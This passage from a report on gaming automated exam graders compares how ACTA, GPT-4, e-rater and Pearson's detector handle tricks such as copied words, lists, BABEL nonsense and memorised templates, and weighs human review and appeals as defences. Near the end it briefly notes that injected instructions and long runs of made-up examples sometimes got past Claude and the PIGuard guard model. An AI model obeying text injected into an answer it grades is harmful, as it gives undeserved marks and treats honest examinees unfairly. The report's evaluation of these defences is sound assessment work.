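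Combining ACTA with four other language models through a statistical method called ridge regression lowered the acceptance rate for copied words to 4.0%, even when they were left out of training. When the training data included all three tricks, the combination lowered the rate for summaries from 3.6% to 2.9% and for lists from 4.1% to 3.5%. Each of these last two improvements amounts to roughly one reply, since there were only about 170 test replies for each trick.

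ACTA remained accurate on honest replies, with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. It could still harm a small group of students without lowering that overall score much. For example, a student who writes "Guillain-Barré syndrome, acute immune-mediated polyneuropathy" gives two acceptable names for the answer, but the reply looks like a list. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues warn that defences must not penalise legitimate ways of answering, especially by non-native speakers, but they don't report results for such groups.

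GPT-4 accepted far fewer lists than the untrained ACTA, but it may not have done better than the retrained version. With only 100 replies for each trick, GPT-4's true rate for lists could be as high as 5%, so its 1% is too close to the retrained ACTA's 4.1% to show which did better, although the paper concludes that GPT-4 did. The two were about equal on summaries, at 3% for GPT-4 and 3.6% for the retrained ACTA. The retrained ACTA did better on copied words, at 1.7% against GPT-4's 11%, and that gap is large enough to trust.

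GPT-4 graded 93% of 100 honest replies correctly. The published rates are consistent with it accepting two of about 33 wrong replies and rejecting five of about 67 right ones. Its explanations suggest that copied words sometimes worked because, when a reply contained only general words, GPT-4 worked out the diagnosis from the question and then credited the student with it.

*ACTA*, by Suen, Yaneva and colleagues, describes a system that flags low-confidence answers for human review, so the system's grade need not be final in live use. The 2025 study doesn't report how many of the accepted lists would have gone to a person, so fewer than 43.5% might be accepted in a real exam.

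### Automatic zeros and human review in Texas

Texas publishes unusually detailed figures on what happens to flagged answers. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million answers to reading and writing questions. Software scored all of them. Human graders then independently scored 28%, and their scores always replaced the software's.

| Reason for human scoring | Share of all answers |
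|---|---|
| Random check | 9.6% |
| Software had low confidence in its score | 16.4% |
| Unusual wording or unusual scores | 2.3% |

If the software grades a cheat's answers with high confidence and nothing flags them, only the random check can reach them, so the often-quoted figure of a quarter overstates the cheat's risk. Each pupil writes two short answers and an essay, so the random check has about a 74% chance of missing all three. That chance would be 42% if the whole quarter were chosen at random.

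Answers automatically get a zero if they are flagged as blank, refusals such as "I don't know", mostly in Spanish, very short, repeated text, or essays copied from the test materials. About 125,000 essays (3.9%) got a zero because at least 80% of their text matched the passage, the question or the directions. The agency doesn't need to prove cheating to give a zero for copying, because an essay without the pupil's own writing doesn't meet the minimum scoring criteria. The copying rule doesn't apply to short answers, where copied words fooled ACTA 6.1% of the time.

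Other flags send an answer to an expert human grader. One flag marks answers with many words that weren't in the software's training data. On every question, experts gave a zero to at least 97% of these answers, so the agency is considering whether to stop sending them to people. If they got an automatic zero instead, the rounded figures imply that a few hundred of the 65,000 answers would lose marks they deserved.

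A flag for unusual scores is a much less reliable sign of a worthless answer. It picks out essays that are very short for the score they received, or whose scores from the software's two models differ by more than one point. Experts gave about 28% of the roughly 30,000 flagged essays no marks for ideas. Automatically giving every flagged essay a zero would have taken marks from more than 21,000 that had earned some.

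### Nonsense essays and the e-rater flags

ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test and the TOEFL English test, uses flags called "advisories" to warn that a score from its essay grader, e-rater, may be unreliable. ETS says that automated systems have traditionally screened for essays that are off-topic, repetitive, memorised, or unusually short or long. In *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016) found that some advisories picked out essays that people and software would score differently more consistently than others did.

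ETS added an advisory in response to the BABEL program, which turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense such as "snowfall is pugnaciously Libertarian". Perelman, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, says BABEL was meant to show that incoherent essays could score highly if they contained the features that software counts. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, gave e-rater more than 100,000 BABEL essays. Most scored 4 or 5, and none set off an existing advisory.

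Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier on e-rater's own measurements, such as how rare an essay's words are. It separated BABEL essays from honest ones without a single error in a test with 41,260 essays. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged 90. (The paper's abstract says 76, which is the number for just one of the five writing tasks.)

Human graders had given 89 of those 90 essays a score of 0 or 1, or found them unscorable. The example in the paper is full of misspellings and misused long words, and looks more like the work of a struggling learner than of a cheat. In a high-stakes exam, ETS sends flagged essays to a human grader, so the flag itself does not harm the examinee.

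The perfect test result shows that the classifier recognises the output of one program, which no examinee could run in an exam room. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that an essay that mixes some nonsense with reasonable text may be harder to detect. They also tried a more general check, which measures how closely an essay's words are related in meaning. It separated most BABEL essays from honest ones on four tasks, but the two groups overlapped considerably on the fifth, which asks for a summary of two sources.

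### Memorised templates in a live exam

Examinees have manipulated automated grading in at least one high-stakes exam, the Pearson Test of English, whose scores can affect access to university, work and residency. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues at Pearson, 2025) describes examinees who memorise an essay with gaps and fill in the topic during the exam. These templates are universal alterations, and websites and social media influencers share them widely, so examinees don't have to find a weakness themselves.

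The researchers built a detector that compares an essay with known templates and with the question, then measures how much original writing remains. In a test on 106 essays, it caught 32 of the 55 that human graders had labelled as heavily templated and flagged none of the other 51. Because that second group was so small, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6%.

Detection rates fell after the first version of the detector went live. Samant and colleagues looked at recent answers and online forums and found that examinees had switched to new templates. Each update raised the rate again, but it fell as word spread. Retraining a grader against a known trick may therefore help for only a few months, and a detection rate measured at launch soon goes out of date. Pearson withheld the rates and dates, so the size of the effect isn't public. Encouragingly, online videos increasingly advise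 examinees to write about the topic in correct English, because a template alone won't earn a high score.

Pearson calls this behaviour "gaming" rather than "cheating". Hughes and Clesham (2024) write in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* that some examinees follow bad advice without meaning to deceive anyone. Pearson's human graders reduce the score if much of the answer is memorised and the rest doesn't adequately address the question. Since 2022, software has also given a zero to answers that exceed a threshold for templated text.

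Before launch, Pearson compared the software with two human graders on 2,000 essays. The graders agreed on 1,530, and the software flagged 16 of those that neither grader had flagged. Pearson reread the 16, found a lot of template text in all of them and reported no confirmed false alarms. This method favors the software, because Pearson reread only essays that the software had already flagged and left out the 470 on which the graders disagreed. Essays by honest examinees who use some stock phrases are probably most common among those 470.

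In 2024 Pearson added human graders for two speaking tasks. If the grader and the software disagree about the content score, a senior grader decides. Pearson also planned to show graders a label such as "Some evidence of gaming". The label could help graders who don't know the latest templates, but it could also bias them against an honest answer. Pearson's trial with 998 examinees didn't test either effect, because its graders didn't see the labels.

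None of these exam bodies reports that an examinee used an injected instruction or a memorised nonsense phrase in a live exam. The medical board's replies were simulated, and a program generated the BABEL essays. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack may leave no record and exam bodies have little reason to publicise one.

### Second readings and appeals

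How much an attack can raise a score depends on how the exam combines human and automated scores. The GRE once used e-rater only to check a human grader. If the two scores were close, the human score stood, and if they weren't, a second person read the essay. Test takers gain nothing by fooling the software under this system, but every essay needs a human reader. Rupp, Bridgeman and a co-author (2017) argued for combining the human and machine scores. If each counted for half, an attack that raised the machine's score by two points would raise the result by one, unless the disagreement led to another reading.

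The TOEFL test now relies more on software. *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that began in January 2026. Human graders score the answers that are difficult for the software to score and check a random sample. ETS also looks for suspicious patterns in the answers after each exam. It doesn't disclose how many answers people read, and Sabancı University's *2026 TOEFL iBT* reports that the university was told some may get no human review. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a cheat's chance of escaping notice, although they can for Texas.

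Second readings are most useful when they are independent. Human graders in Texas don't see the software's score. Two of them read every essay sent for human scoring, and if their scores differ by more than one point, an expert decides the score. A second person reads a quarter of the short answers sent for human scoring.

Pearson divides each examinee's answers among several graders, according to its *PTE changes 2025*. This limits the influence of any one harsh or lenient grader, but it may also keep graders from noticing an odd phrase that recurs across an examinee's answers.

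Appeals mainly protect honest examinees. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), parents or school staff can ask for a human rescore through their district, for a fee that the state waives if the score changes. A pupil wrongly given an automatic zero can get it corrected this way, but only if someone notices and is willing to risk the fee.

### Counting successes in a single trial

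Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, recommend that an exam body measure its exposure to attacks before it puts a grader into use. Cahill and colleagues report that this work found large differences between three short-answer graders, which nobody could have predicted from the graders' designs alone.

The trial should follow the same answers through every check and include only attacks that a real examinee could carry out. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

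| Step | Answers remaining |
|---|---|
| Human graders confirm that the answers are wrong, and the researchers alter them | 100 |
| The automated grader accepts the altered version | 40 |
| It had rejected the original version | 30 |
| Subject experts find that the altered version is still wrong | 27 |
| Neither software nor a human grader flags it | 18 |

The combined success rate is 18%, less than half the 40% that a simple count of acceptances would give. With 100 answers, the true rate could be from about 12% to 27%. If a human grader rereads a flagged answer and still gives it the mark, that answer should count as a success too. The trial also needs a large set of honest answers, because a system that flagged everything would reduce the success rate to zero.

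Multiplying rates from published studies can replace a trial only if being accepted and being flagged are unrelated. Suppose one study finds that a grader accepts 40% of altered answers, and another finds that reviewers flag 50% of them. If acceptance and flagging are unrelated, 20 out of 100 altered answers would be accepted without a flag (0.40 × 0.50).

| Where the 50 flags fall | Accepted and flagged | Accepted and not flagged |
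|---|---|---|
| Equally on accepted and rejected answers | 20 | 20 |
| Mostly on accepted answers | 35 | 5 |
| Mostly on rejected answers | 10 | 30 |

Multiplying an attack's success rate by its rate of escaping detection could overstate or understate the threat. It would overstate the threat from inserted adverbs, because they tend to work on borderline answers, which a low-confidence rule also sends to people. It can understate the threat when a guard model checks the answers. Claude already resisted most handwritten instructions, which PIGuard catches best, but the long series of made-up examples got past both more often.

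Separate studies also use different answers, attacks and reviewers. ACTA accepted 43.5% of the medical lists, and 82% of the ratings of altered school answers in the 2022 survey were below the level that counted as suspicious. The product of these rates, 36%, would not describe any real exam, because it combines lists of diagnoses with children's science answers that contain an extra adverb. To find the combined rate for the medical exam, the board would have to put its simulated lists through its own human review and count how many still earned the mark.
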